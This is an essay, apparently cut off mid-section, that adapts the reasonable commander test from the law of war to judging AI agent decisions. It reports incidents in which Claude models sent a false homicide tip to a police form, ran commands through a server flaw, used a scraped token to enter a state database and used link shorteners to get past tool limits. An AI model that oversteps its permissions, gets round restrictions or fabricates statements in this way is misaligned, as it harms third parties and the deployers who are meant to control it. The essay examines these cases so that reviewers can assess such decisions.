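# Judging AI decisions by the reasonable commander test

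## The legal test and why it might suit AI agents

The reasonable commander test is a standard for judging military decisions made under uncertainty. It is part of international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought. A reviewer asks whether a reasonable commander, with the information reasonably available at the time, could have made the same decision, and disregards the outcome. Lawyers developed the test for human officers, but AI systems now also act on partial information, both in war and in ordinary business. Anyone who judges one of their decisions after it has gone wrong faces much the same problem that military courts have faced since the 1940s.

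Three rules of humanitarian law matter most here, and all of them appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and direct their attacks only at military targets. Article 51 bans attacking civilians as such. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Under Article 57, which covers precautions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible (roughly, everything practically possible at the time) to verify that the target is military, and must choose means that keep civilian harm low. They must call the attack off if the harm looks likely to be excessive. All these duties depend on what someone believes or expects before the attack. A planner cannot know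 how many people will be in a building when the bomb lands, so a court that later reviews the decision has to choose which facts to judge it on.

### Rendulic in Finnmark

The best-known answer comes from Nuremberg, where a United States military tribunal tried a group of German generals in the Hostage case of 1947 and 1948, mainly for reprisal killings and other crimes in occupied Yugoslavia and Greece. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, also faced a charge about Norway. He had commanded the 20th Mountain Army on its retreat from Finland, and from the autumn of 1944 his troops devastated the northern province of Finnmark, removing the population, burning the houses, blowing up bridges and roads and wrecking the ports. The damage was still visible three years later, according to the judgment, which the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints at length. Rendulic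 argued in his defence that he had expected a strong Soviet force to pursue him. Soviet troops did cross into the far east of Norway, but they stopped there.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibited the destruction of enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently required it. The judges conceded that, in retrospect, one could well conclude that the destruction in Finnmark had not met this standard. But they held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

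Rendulic's situation had appeared bad. Finland had made a separate peace with the Soviet Union in September and given the Germans two weeks to leave, and two of his three corps had to fight their way out over about 1,000 kilometres of poor roads. In mid-October Germany recalled his four best divisions, which cut the army's strength roughly in half. The Soviet troops behind him were very good, and they had two or three land routes open to them and ships that could land troops in his rear. Cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges also cited the gun emplacements and foxholes his men had dug along the way as physical evidence that the army expected an attack. They held that on these facts he could "honestly conclude" that urgent military necessity warranted the destruction, and that even if he had judged wrongly, he had committed no crime. The acquittal covered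 only this charge, and the tribunal sentenced him to twenty years for his other crimes, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's list of the sentences.

Lawyers took a general rule from the passage and named it after him. Under the Rendulic Rule, a court judges a battlefield decision on the facts as the commander saw them, not on what became known later.

### What the judges did not check

The Rendulic case is an awkward one to build on. An international team of historians, lawyers and ethicists re-examined it for its seventy-fifth anniversary, and one of the editors, Nobuo Hayashi, summarised their findings in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). The most damaging finding is that, according to papers of the time, Rendulic thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region or the forced removal of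 everyone in it. He and his senior officers wanted to get the army out and regarded the larger scheme as a distraction. The scheme came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi commissioner for Norway, whose regime stood to fall if the government in exile returned to a liberated north. Hitler approved it on 28 October 1944, and Rendulic passed the order down the next day. If the historians are right, Rendulic carried out a political order and supplied the military reason later, rather than making an honest mistake about military necessity.

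The prosecutors did give the judges material to test his account against. In their closing statement, preserved in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948), they argued that the main Soviet force had halted around 21 October and that none of Rendulic's troops had seen a Russian for more than a week when he gave the order. They added that he knew from spies, reconnaissance flights and other sources that the Soviet force was too small to invade Norway. Ferdinand Jodl, one of his corps commanders, had testified that the order was so plainly unnecessary that he would resign his commission before carrying it out again.

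Some of this is doubtful. In Hayashi's chronology the Red Army reached the Norwegian town of Kirkenes on 25 October and was still fighting German troops near the Tana River in early November, so the claim of a week without contact looks mistaken. The prosecutors were also partly guessing about intelligence when they thought it "safe to assume" that German agents had stayed behind in Finland.

The objection from scale and timing is much harder to answer. Fear of pursuit along a road is a reason to blow up the road, but a poor reason to burn every house within forty miles on either side, as the prosecutors said the army did, or to keep burning them until the German surrender in 1945. On the historians' account, by late November it was increasingly clear to Rendulic himself that an invasion from the east was unlikely, although other threats remained, including a landing from the sea. A careful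 court would have asked, for each place and each week, what he knew and what he could have found out. Hayashi complains that the judges instead took Rendulic's description of the danger at face value and never explained what made the conditions "sufficient" for his conclusion.

Mateusz Piątkowski, a Polish lawyer, had noticed the same gap ten years earlier. In *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (2013), he writes that the judges never showed why scorched earth was a reasonable response to the offensive that Rendulic feared. He also quotes Rendulic's testimony about reconnaissance. The dates in it are odd, because Rendulic described the darkness and long flying distances of mid-November, but he had given the order about two weeks earlier.

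Some 500 days before the acquittal, the International Military Tribunal, which tried the leading Nazis, had convicted Rendulic's superior Alfred Jodl (Ferdinand's brother) on the same facts. The chapter *The Inclusion of Finnmark’s Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, in the anniversary volume, compares the two verdicts and concludes that the American tribunal did not consider all the available information.

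Sean Watts, another member of the anniversary team, could not establish where in international law the judges had found the rule, but he regards it as well settled today because states have since written it into their laws and military manuals. Hayashi sensibly concludes that the faults of the case need not invalidate the rule, because the judges could have refused to use hindsight and still disbelieved Rendulic. Anyone who borrows the rule should keep those two steps separate. A ban on hindsight determines which facts count, but someone still has to check whether the decision-maker's account of them is true.

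### Why an honest belief is not enough

The judges used the word "honestly". Honesty alone would excuse a commander who sincerely believed something absurd, or one who deliberately avoided learning the facts. Hayashi quotes the sentence twice, once correctly and once with "reasonably" in place of "honestly". The slip is easy to make because modern law requires the commander's belief to be both honest and reasonable.

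The tribunal was already stricter elsewhere in the same judgment. It held that a commanding general in occupied territory must ask for more information when the reports he receives are incomplete, and that if he doesn't, he cannot plead his own neglect as a defence. Walter Kuntze, who had commanded in the Balkans, claimed he had never heard that Jews and Gypsies in his area were in concentration camps. The tribunal replied that he "cannot close his eyes to what is going on around him", according to the text printed by the United Nations War Crimes Commission. So ignorance counted against Kuntze but in favour of Rendulic. The difference can be defended, since Kuntze's headquarters had received the reports, whereas nobody could give Rendulic a report of Soviet intentions. But the judges never asked how hard Rendulic had tried to get one.

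The requirement of reasonableness follows from the duty to take precautions. Article 57 would be worth little if an attacker could skip the checking and then rely on the sincerity of his unchecked belief. Piątkowski has an example from the first morning of the Second World War. German dive bombers attacked the Polish town of Wieluń, and some writers maintain that the airmen were acting on intelligence of military activity in the area. Suppose they believed it. On his account two reconnaissance aircraft went ahead to look, failed to find the town in the fog, and the bombers took off regardless. Polish investigators later found that there had been no military activity in the town since 30 August. The belief would fail the test even if every pilot had held it sincerely, because the unit had arranged a check and went ahead without the result. (Historians disagree about the purpose of the reconnaissance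 flights, so the example is safer as an illustration than as a verdict.)

He also separates errors from accidents. An error involves a mistaken belief, so we can ask whether that belief was reasonable. In May 1999, American bombers on a NATO operation hit the building they had aimed at in Belgrade, believing it housed a Yugoslav supply directorate. It was the Chinese embassy, and three people died. When a missile fails and hits the wrong house, there is no mistaken belief about that house to assess. The distinction also applies to software, where a wrong judgment about a file and a disk fault can destroy the same data.

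Criminal lawyers are less united than this suggests. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, allows a defence of mistake of fact in Article 32, and Piątkowski reports that most authors think an honest mistake is enough. Hayashi wants the court to require a reasonable one, partly to exclude commanders who chose not to know. This disagreement is about guilt, and a general may lack the guilty mind that a conviction requires and still have launched an attack that broke the rules. For an AI agent, only the question of whether it broke the rules is of much use to a reviewer, because the agent is not facing a conviction and there is no agreed way to establish that its belief was sincere. A reviewer can often establish what information the agent had and what it could have looked up.

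### The modern wording

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) gave the test a fuller form in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), its judgment on the man who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo for almost two years of the siege. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges imagined "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made reasonable use of whatever information was available, and asked if that person could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Commanders who kept themselves ignorant cannot use that as a defence, because the imagined person is well informed. The test also rules out judging commanders with hindsight, since it places that person in their circumstances at the time. The requirement of reasonable use covers commanders who had the right report but drew a foolish conclusion from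 it.

The tribunal's own digest of the case, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), notes that the proportionality rule refers to harm "expected" and advantage "anticipated", not to the actual damage. This wording can count against a commander as well as for him. In one shelling incident, half the victims turned out to be soldiers, but the judges still held that the attack, when it was planned, could clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

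Under the Galić formula, an attack is disproportionate if a reasonable person could have expected excessive casualties. On whether the victim was a civilian, however, the same judges required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could *not* have believed him to be a combatant. Where reasonable people might differ, the attacker therefore fails the test for proportionality but passes the one for civilian status. The reasonable commander test follows the more lenient approach, so a decision passes if a reasonable commander could have made it, even if another reasonable commander would have held fire.

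States have endorsed the ban on hindsight in statements attached to their acceptance of Additional Protocol I. *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions* (Gaudreau, 2003) lists nearly 150 statements attached to the Protocol, from 34 states and on many subjects. In January 1998 the United Kingdom declared that commanders have to decide on their assessment of the information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time" (text from the treaty database of the World Intellectual Property Organization). Canada had used almost the same words in 1990, and had added that nobody may judge such decisions on information that came to light afterwards. Germany explicitly rejected hindsight, and the Galić judges cited its declaration.

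These governments agree about later information. They are less uniform about information that the commander lacked but might have obtained:

| State | Information that counts |
|---|---|
| Austria | Information "actually available" at the time of the decision |
| United Kingdom, Canada | Information "reasonably available" at the relevant time |
| Belgium | Relevant information then available that it was "feasible for him to obtain" |

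Belgium's wording may cover a report that lies unread in a neighbouring headquarters, but Austria's may not. The statements' legal weight depends partly on whether they are reservations or interpretative declarations. A reservation changes a treaty's effect for the state that makes it, while an interpretative declaration only explains how the state reads the treaty. Gaudreau points out that the label a government chooses does not determine which kind a statement is. Up to 2003, no other party had objected to any of the statements.

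The Rome Statute sets an even higher threshold for a criminal conviction. Under Article 8, an attacker commits the war crime of disproportionate attack only if he knows that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. Under Additional Protocol I, the harm need only be "excessive". Because of the extra word, some attacks break the Protocol's rule without making anyone a war criminal.

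### Borrowing the test

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Both raise the question of what was knowable at the time of the decision. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), AI that informs military decisions on whom or what to attack is already a reality. Civilian agents tidy file systems, answer customers and pay bills, and they too have to act before all the facts are known.

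The main reason for borrowing the test is that it does not judge a decision by its result. If a company scores its agents by results alone, an agent that guesses correctly gets the same mark as one that checked. An agent that took every sensible step but failed because of something nobody could have foreseen gets the same mark as a reckless one. If the company then uses those marks to train its agents or choose between them, it will end up favouring gambles that usually succeed. Hayashi raises the reverse problem in Rendulic's case. Had the Soviet army come after all, the ruined province would have slowed it down, and the decision would have looked wise although its real purpose was political. A reviewer applying the test must therefore disregard good results as well as bad ones.

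When an agent makes thousands of decisions and its errors are frequent and minor, counting failures is a good way to judge it, because luck averages out. It is also easier than reconstructing what the agent could have known. Counting works badly when failures are rare and serious, because a bad gamble with a small chance of disaster usually produces a long run of good results too. The owner of a deleted database will also want to know about that particular deletion, whatever the agent's overall failure rate.

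Agents also offer an advantage because many of them leave a decision record, which is stored, timestamped evidence of what the agent was given, looked up, estimated and did. The Nuremberg judges had to rely heavily on Rendulic's own account, given three years later, of how he had seen the threat.

The main doubt is that the test was built for human judgment. Military lawyers make allowances for decisions made in the heat of the moment by people who may be frightened or exhausted. Valentin Jeutner, a contributor to the anniversary volume, describes the test as an exercise in taking another person's perspective, which includes empathy. It is unclear how someone would take the perspective of a program. An agent may read ten thousand files in a minute and then misread a date that no clerk would get wrong. Allowances for a tired officer do not obviously extend to an agent, especially outside combat,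 when it could have stopped to ask.

The test is also forgiving by design. A decision passes if some reasonable commander could have made it. For the crime of attacking civilians, the Galić judges accepted recklessness but not mere negligence. The Rome Statute requires that the expected civilian harm be "clearly" excessive. The prosecution must also prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, a standard the Nuremberg judges restated in their judgment, as the Nuremberg Trials Project's transcript shows. Many poor decisions can therefore pass. But the requirements specific to criminal law exist largely to protect an accused person from unjust punishment, and an agent has no liberty to lose. A reviewer can drop those requirements and keep the rest of the test, which covers what information the agent had, its effort to get more, and whether its conclusion was sound.

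Even that may be too generous to the test. Two other contributors to the volume, Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale, object to the phrases "tragic mistakes" and "awful but lawful" in reports of American drone strikes, which they say make civilian deaths look blameless and inevitable. A company could use "reasonable error" about its agents in the same way. Talbert and Wolfendale also observe that whether a drone operator's belief is reasonable may depend on judgments superiors had already made. An agent's belief may likewise depend on choices by its deployer, the organisation that puts it to work and sets its permissions. Hayashi ends his summary by asking what it means for information to be available to a decision-maker, "human or otherwise", and leaves the question open.

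### The questions for a review, and an example

The reviewer is whoever judges the decision afterwards, such as a tribunal, an investigator, a safety team or perhaps another AI model. The test has seven questions, which the reviewer works through in order.

1. Whose decision is under review, and with what real or imagined decision-maker should the reviewer compare it?
2. What information was reasonably available before the decision?
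3. Could anyone rely on the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty?
4. How sure did the agent have to be before it acted?
5. Which precautions were feasible, and did the agent take them?
6. Would the verdict be the same if the reviewer did not know the outcome, given that people who know how an event ended tend to think it was predictable?
7. Has the error recurred so often that it is no longer a reasonable one?

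An invented case illustrates the questions. A company tells an AI agent to free up storage. The agent finds a volume (a block of disk space) that looks unused and estimates a 95% chance that it is unused. Deleting the volume gains $200 if it is unused and loses $20,000 if it is in use. Asking the owner costs $20 and gives a certain answer, and the agent then deletes the volume only if it is unused.

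| | Volume is unused | Volume is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimate | 95% | 5% |
| Delete without asking | Gain $200 | Lose $20,000 |
| Ask the owner first | Gain $180 | Lose $20 |

If the 95% figure is accurate, nineteen in twenty such deletions will end well. A reviewer who looks only at results will record nineteen good decisions and one bad one, even though the agent had the same evidence and took the same step all twenty times. The agent could also have got the owner's answer for $20. Under Austria's wording, a reviewer might consider only the 95% figure, but under Belgium's, the owner's answer would also count because it was feasible to obtain.

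## Whose decision is judged, and against what comparator

When an AI agent deletes the wrong volume, the loss usually results from several decisions, made by different people or systems at different times. The agent chose to delete the volume. Its deployer had earlier chosen to have it free up storage and to let it delete things. The model's developer had chosen how much to test it before release. If the agent only recommended the deletion, an employee also chose to approve it. Any one of these choices can be sound while the others are careless, so the reviewer has to judge them separately.

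The split also affects what the agent could have done. In the storage example, the agent can get the owner's answer for $20. If the company had never given the agent a way to contact owners, the agent could only have deleted the volume or left it alone. The company would then be responsible for the failure to ask, because it could have set up a message channel. A reviewer might still fault the agent for deleting the volume.

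### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways it had not intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

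On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a Philadelphia police form for tips from the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" around the street named on the page. The website contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

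The model's own choice is easy to judge. Because it had to make up its own task, it could have picked a harmless one, or filled in the form and stopped before sending it. It also had the facts it needed, since the page showed that the killing was real and that the form went to the police. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but a reviewer doesn't need to know the motive to conclude that nobody should send the police an invented witness statement.

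Anthropic had also made choices. It had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things, or submit anything destructive. But by its own account the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the model had to infer that for itself. A model that performs tasks on random live web pages will sooner or later reach a form that a real person reads. Anthropic could have foreseen this without foreseeing this particular police site, and could have blocked submissions or run the test on saved copies of pages.

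Anthropic was also slow to notice the tip. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it on 7 October, or on the 8th by Anthropic's account, and called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came from poor monitoring, and only about nine days came from slow reporting. The delay has no bearing on whether the model acted reasonably in July.

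In another incident, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project, and the model took an access token from a public dashboard and used it to get into a state agency's database without paying the agency's charge. More of the fault lies with the model here because statistics is an ordinary task to give an agent, although a reviewer would still want to know what limits the researcher had set. Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it ought to stop. The term fits the database case much better than the false tip. Nothing stood in the model's way when it filled in the form to send it, so training a model to stop at obstacles would probably not have prevented the tip.

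Anthropic was both the developer and the deployer here, so "the company" covers two decisions. If a bank had run the same test with the same model, the bank would answer for the random pages and the gap in the instructions, and Anthropic would answer for how it had trained and tested the model. Anthropic drew a similar line in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it blamed some earlier incidents on both its operational security and faults in the models' behaviour.

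Anthropic was also the reviewer, and the account of what the model had been told comes from the company, much as the account of the Soviet threat in Finnmark came largely from Rendulic. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. He has a point, because a company that develops, deploys and investigates the same agent can shift blame between the model and the set-up, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

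No person approved the Philadelphia tip before it went out. When someone does approve an agent's recommendation, the approval is a separate decision only if that person had the time, information and authority to refuse. An employee who has to approve 300 deletions an hour has twelve seconds for each. If a deletion goes wrong, the reviewer should look first at whoever set that pace.

### A competent person in the same job

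Once the reviewer knows whose decision is under review, they choose a comparator, the real or imagined decision-maker against whom they measure the decision, such as the reasonable commander. For an AI agent, the obvious equivalent is a competent person doing the same job. That comparison would have settled the Philadelphia case at once, because no competent office worker assigned to try out websites would invent a murder witness.

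Britain has chosen this comparator for self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write safety principles aimed at making the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A second aim is for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without the cars. The government published draft principles for consultation in June 2026, and the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes how it arrived at them.

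The official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland had earlier proposed three possible standards. A self-driving car might have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. When a previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

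The careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The draft therefore says that any comparison should use drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the traffic rules. Critics still thought the standard was too low for a machine with better sensors and faster reactions. The department kept it partly because nobody had defined a higher, measurable standard, and partly because a draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same words.

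It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. There were too few self-driving cars in Britain to produce meaningful statistics, and collision figures would arrive only after the decision to let the cars on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, driving to suit the weather and staying within the limits of the car's design. The department expects this approach also to help the government judge whether a car met the standard in a particular collision. An overall collision rate could not support that judgment, which is close to the one made under the reasonable commander test.

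"Careful and competent" still needs a clearer definition. Respondents didn't give one, and people in the department's public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, although they could readily describe the behaviour they meant. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, in which the careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Other fields could copy this. For the storage agent, the comparator might be an administrator the company would trust to train new staff.

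A human comparator is imperfect because agents and people are good and bad at different things. It is too lenient about work that software does easily. An administrator who deletes a volume without reading 40,000 log entries is behaving normally, but an agent that could have read them in a minute has less of an excuse. It may be too strict where a person would rely on knowledge that nobody gave the agent, such as a remark overheard in the office about a project restarting in spring. The deployer is responsible for that missing knowledge, having decided what the agent could see.

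### A person with the machine's advantages

A stricter comparator is a person with the agent's data and speed who never gets tired or distracted. The American self-driving car company Waymo (2022) introduced a similar model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It represents a human driver who always pays attention, and the company acknowledges that such a driver "simply does not exist in the human population". The model still has human reaction times. In another post, Waymo (2022) reported using NIEON, along with other methods, to help decide whether its cars were ready to run without a human driver in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco.

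Simulations based on ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler put both the NIEON model and Waymo's software in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. In 16 conflicts, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the NIEON model prevented 10. That difference is too small to show much about which is better. The six collisions that the model failed to prevent are more interesting to a reviewer because they suggest that even a driver who never looks away will sometimes crash, so a crash alone does not show that the car drove unreasonably.

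The department's consultation also cites research by Waymo which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. This is good evidence that the cars are safer than ordinary traffic, but a reviewer can't use it to determine whether one of them should have braked earlier in a particular incident. A simulation of the incident might show that.

In simulations, NIEON starts from the position that Waymo's software has already reached, so it shows only what an attentive driver would do from there. If the car had approached a blind junction too fast, the model would start at the same speed. This limitation affects other reviews too, because an agent can respond sensibly to an emergency that it caused an hour earlier. To address the limitation, Waymo (2026) introduced the Reference Driver, a newer model developed with TU Delft in the Netherlands. It simulates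 how a careful and competent driver revises beliefs as a situation develops, allows for uncertainty about what others will do, and avoids dangerous situations in the first place.

Waymo helped design the comparator it uses to judge its own cars, which is a reason for caution. It has made the research code available for academic use and says it is working with regulators and standards bodies, so outsiders can at least check the assumptions.

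This comparator suits machines better than an ordinary person does, because it doesn't excuse an agent for being as inattentive as a human. But it can easily become too strict. A reviewer who imagines a person with unlimited reading time will think the agent should have found almost any relevant document in the company's files. The imagined person should have only the data the agent could reach and the time it had. The comparator is also too lax about any skill in which good agents outperform a person who has the same data.

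### A well-built system of the same date

The reviewer could also compare the agent with other AI systems. In *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), the legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn proposed a standard for algorithms in tort law, under which people claim compensation for harm. A driverless car can cause the same accident as a human driver, and a medical program can make the same wrong diagnosis as a doctor. Courts ask whether the human was negligent but have traditionally treated the algorithm only as a tool. She argued that this leads to odd results and that courts could also ask whether the algorithm acted reasonably.

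She considered the objections that algorithms are not persons and that judging the algorithm may add nothing to judging its programmer. The Philadelphia case is a fair answer to the second. No programmer wrote the tip or chose that website, so reviewing the programmers' work would leave out the act that the police complained about. In *How Can I Tell If My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021), Chagal-Feferkorn asked what the standard should contain and concluded that reasonableness is generally a workable test for self-learning algorithms, provided it accounts for how their decisions differ from human ones.

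A practical advantage of using well-built systems as the comparator is that the reviewer can run them. If five comparable agents of the same date get the same files and the same instruction, and four of them contact the owner before deleting anything, the fifth agent's decision not to do so needs a strong justification. The reviewer must use systems that existed at the time of the decision. AI improves so quickly that a model released six months later may easily avoid the mistake, and comparing the agent with that model would be judging it with hindsight.

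This comparator is too lax when a whole generation of systems has the same fault. If all five agents delete the volume without asking, the agent under review passes, even though the owner has good reason to be angry. The comparator can also be too strict on small, cheap models if the reviewer compares them with the best available. But if a cheap model was unfit for the job, the mistake was the deployer's decision to use it.

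### A reasonable deployer

A reasonable deployer matches an agent's task, permissions and supervision to its known faults. This comparator applies to the company that deployed the agent, so it cannot replace the other comparators. In the Philadelphia case, it requires someone to ask before the test begins what would happen if the model reached a form with real consequences.

The test is too lax if "reasonable" means whatever most companies do, because in a new industry most companies may be careless. It is too strict if the reviewer treats every mistake as foreseeable because everyone knows AI makes mistakes, since no deployer could then pass. The reviewer has to identify a specific kind of risk that the deployer knew of or could have discovered, and a step that would have reduced it.

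Applied to the storage example, the comparators would behave roughly as follows.

| Comparator | What it would have done about the volume |
|---|---|
| Competent administrator | Asked the owner, because a message costs little and a wrong guess costs a lot |
| Administrator with the agent's data and speed | Searched all the accessible records for signs of use, then asked if any doubt remained |
| Well-built AI agent of the same date | Whatever comparable agents do when a reviewer gives them the same case |
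| Reasonable deployer | Given the agent a way to reach owners and required an owner's approval before any deletion |

The best main comparator for the agent's act seems to be a competent person with the agent's data and speed. An ordinary competent person is a useful minimum, since an agent that does something no sensible employee would do should fail even if all competing systems do it too. Other AI systems are more useful for judging the developer, because they show what was technically possible at the time. A reasonable deployer is the comparator for judging the deployer.

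### When the experts disagree

All of these comparators assume that competent people would do roughly the same thing, but there is evidence that they would not when applying the rule of proportionality. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested this in *Unreliable Protection* (2020). According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American citizens. Each participant read two military scenarios and judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

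The experts did not converge on an answer. The degree of agreement among Americans differed widely from that among non-Americans, for both academics and officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, explained that the rule requires a number for converting military value into permitted deaths, and that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". The team had hoped the experts would help find it.

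If reasonable commanders give such different answers, there may be no reasonable commander to compare anyone with. The usual reply is that the test allows a range of answers rather than a single right one. Suppose ten experienced officers each state the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a certain headquarters, and their answers run from 3 to 40. All ten would accept an attack expected to kill 2 civilians, and none would accept one expected to kill 60. Only some would accept an attack expected to kill 20, but that is enough for it to pass the test.

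This reply is sound, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on the most permissive officer. If an eleventh officer answers 400, someone has to decide whether his answer extends the range or is unreasonable, and no survey can settle that. A panel of Israeli officers might also produce a different range from a panel of Americans.

The same study gives some grounds for keeping the comparator. Unlike the ordinary citizens, the experts and officers did well on sensitivity to relevant factors, meaning that their answers responded to the things that ought to matter. They seem to have agreed more about what to weigh than about where to set the threshold. A reviewer can test an AI agent in the same way, by running it repeatedly on one case and changing a single fact each time. An agent that accepts the same risk for a trivial gain as for a large one fails this test, whatever the right threshold is.

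Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concluded from the disagreement that reviews of proportionality should focus on the process before the attack and the investigation after it. A 2022 follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argued that the disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance, and proposed an approach based on virtue ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with good character. Cohen's suggestion is easier to apply to software than virtue ethics is. Many civilian cases are also simpler than military ones, because the deployer can state in advance how much risk it will accept for how much gain. The deployer is then responsible if that figure is a bad one.

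### Whether the judgment has to be human

Some lawyers think no machine can meet the reasonable commander standard, however good its answers are. Jessica Dorsey (2025) holds that the standard depends on a human's judgment of the context. Taylor Kate Woodcock makes a related argument about legal reasoning. To decide whether harm would be excessive, a commander has to interpret a situation and weigh things that have no common unit. A program that recommends an answer has found patterns in data, which she considers a different activity even if it produces the same answer.

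Michael Schmitt, Kevin Jon Heller and others hold that the lawfulness of using an autonomous weapon depends on whether the attack complies with distinction, proportionality and precautions in the place where it happens. On this view, a system that can comply in an empty stretch of sea may be unlawful to use in a town. Heller also objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, when real soldiers are often frightened, angry or wrong.

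Separating the decisions removes part of this dispute. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a commander who relies on a program's recommendation is still deciding. A reviewer can ask whether a reasonable commander would have relied on it in that situation. The two sides still disagree about a commander who approves a recommendation without weighing it, when the attack was proportionate on the information available. In Dorsey and Woodcock's view, nobody has made the judgment the law requires, while in Schmitt and Heller's, the attack itself may well have been lawful. Schmitt and Heller's position fits the wording of the proportionality rule, which concerns expected harm, but Article 57 places duties on people, and a commander who simply clicks "approve" has probably not done everything feasible. Civilian work often has no rule that a person must decide, so Dorsey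 and Woodcock's objection has less force there.

Dorsey also claims that such systems leave no room for uncertainty, which is mistaken as a general description of the technology. Many programs that classify images or text produce a probability for each possible label, Waymo's Reference Driver allows for uncertainty about other road users, and the storage agent gives its estimate as 95%. Her claim is more convincing when applied to what the person at the screen sees. If the software labels everything above 50% as "military", a building at 51% looks the same as one at 99%. Even an accurate probability that a building is an arms depot doesn't settle how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy it.

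### What a finding against an agent is for

A finding that an AI agent acted unreasonably is closer to an air accident report than to a criminal conviction. A criminal court convicts someone who had a guilty mind and whom it can punish. An AI agent's intentions are as hard to establish as the sincerity of its beliefs. The agent is not a legal person, and the International Criminal Court can try only human beings. It has no money of its own to pay a fine, and a prison sentence means little for a program that its owner can copy.

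Its most immediate use is to show what needs repair. By the time Anthropic disclosed the incidents in October, it had cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It had also built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in trials, and it was changing how it trains its models. The first two measures address Claude's surroundings, and the new training addresses Claude's own behaviour. Blaming only the model, or only the set-up, would have supported just part of this work.

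The finding can also help decide whether an agent keeps its permissions and whether an injured party gets compensation. Any penalty has to fall on a person or a company, and it should depend on a separate finding about what that person or company did. Otherwise a deployer could escape a penalty by blaming the model, or receive one for an error that no reasonable deployer would have anticipated. The agent can fail the test while the deployer and the developer both pass. In the storage example, nobody would then deserve punishment, but the company could still compensate the owner for the lost data and take away the agent's power to delete.

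## What information was reasonably available

After separating the agent's decision from those of the people around it, the reviewer has to work out what information was reasonably available to each decision-maker. That means whatever the decision-maker knew or could have found out with reasonable effort before deciding. This is fairly easy to establish for a single agent with a good log, but much harder for a large organisation, as in the case of the American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026.

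### The procedure

The reviewer can reconstruct the available information in four steps.

1. Fix the moment of decision, which is the last point at which the decision-maker could still have stopped or changed course.
2. List what the agent had in front of it, such as instructions, files, messages and search results.
3. List what it could have looked up or asked for with the tools, permissions and time it had.
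4. Exclude anything that nobody could have obtained until later.

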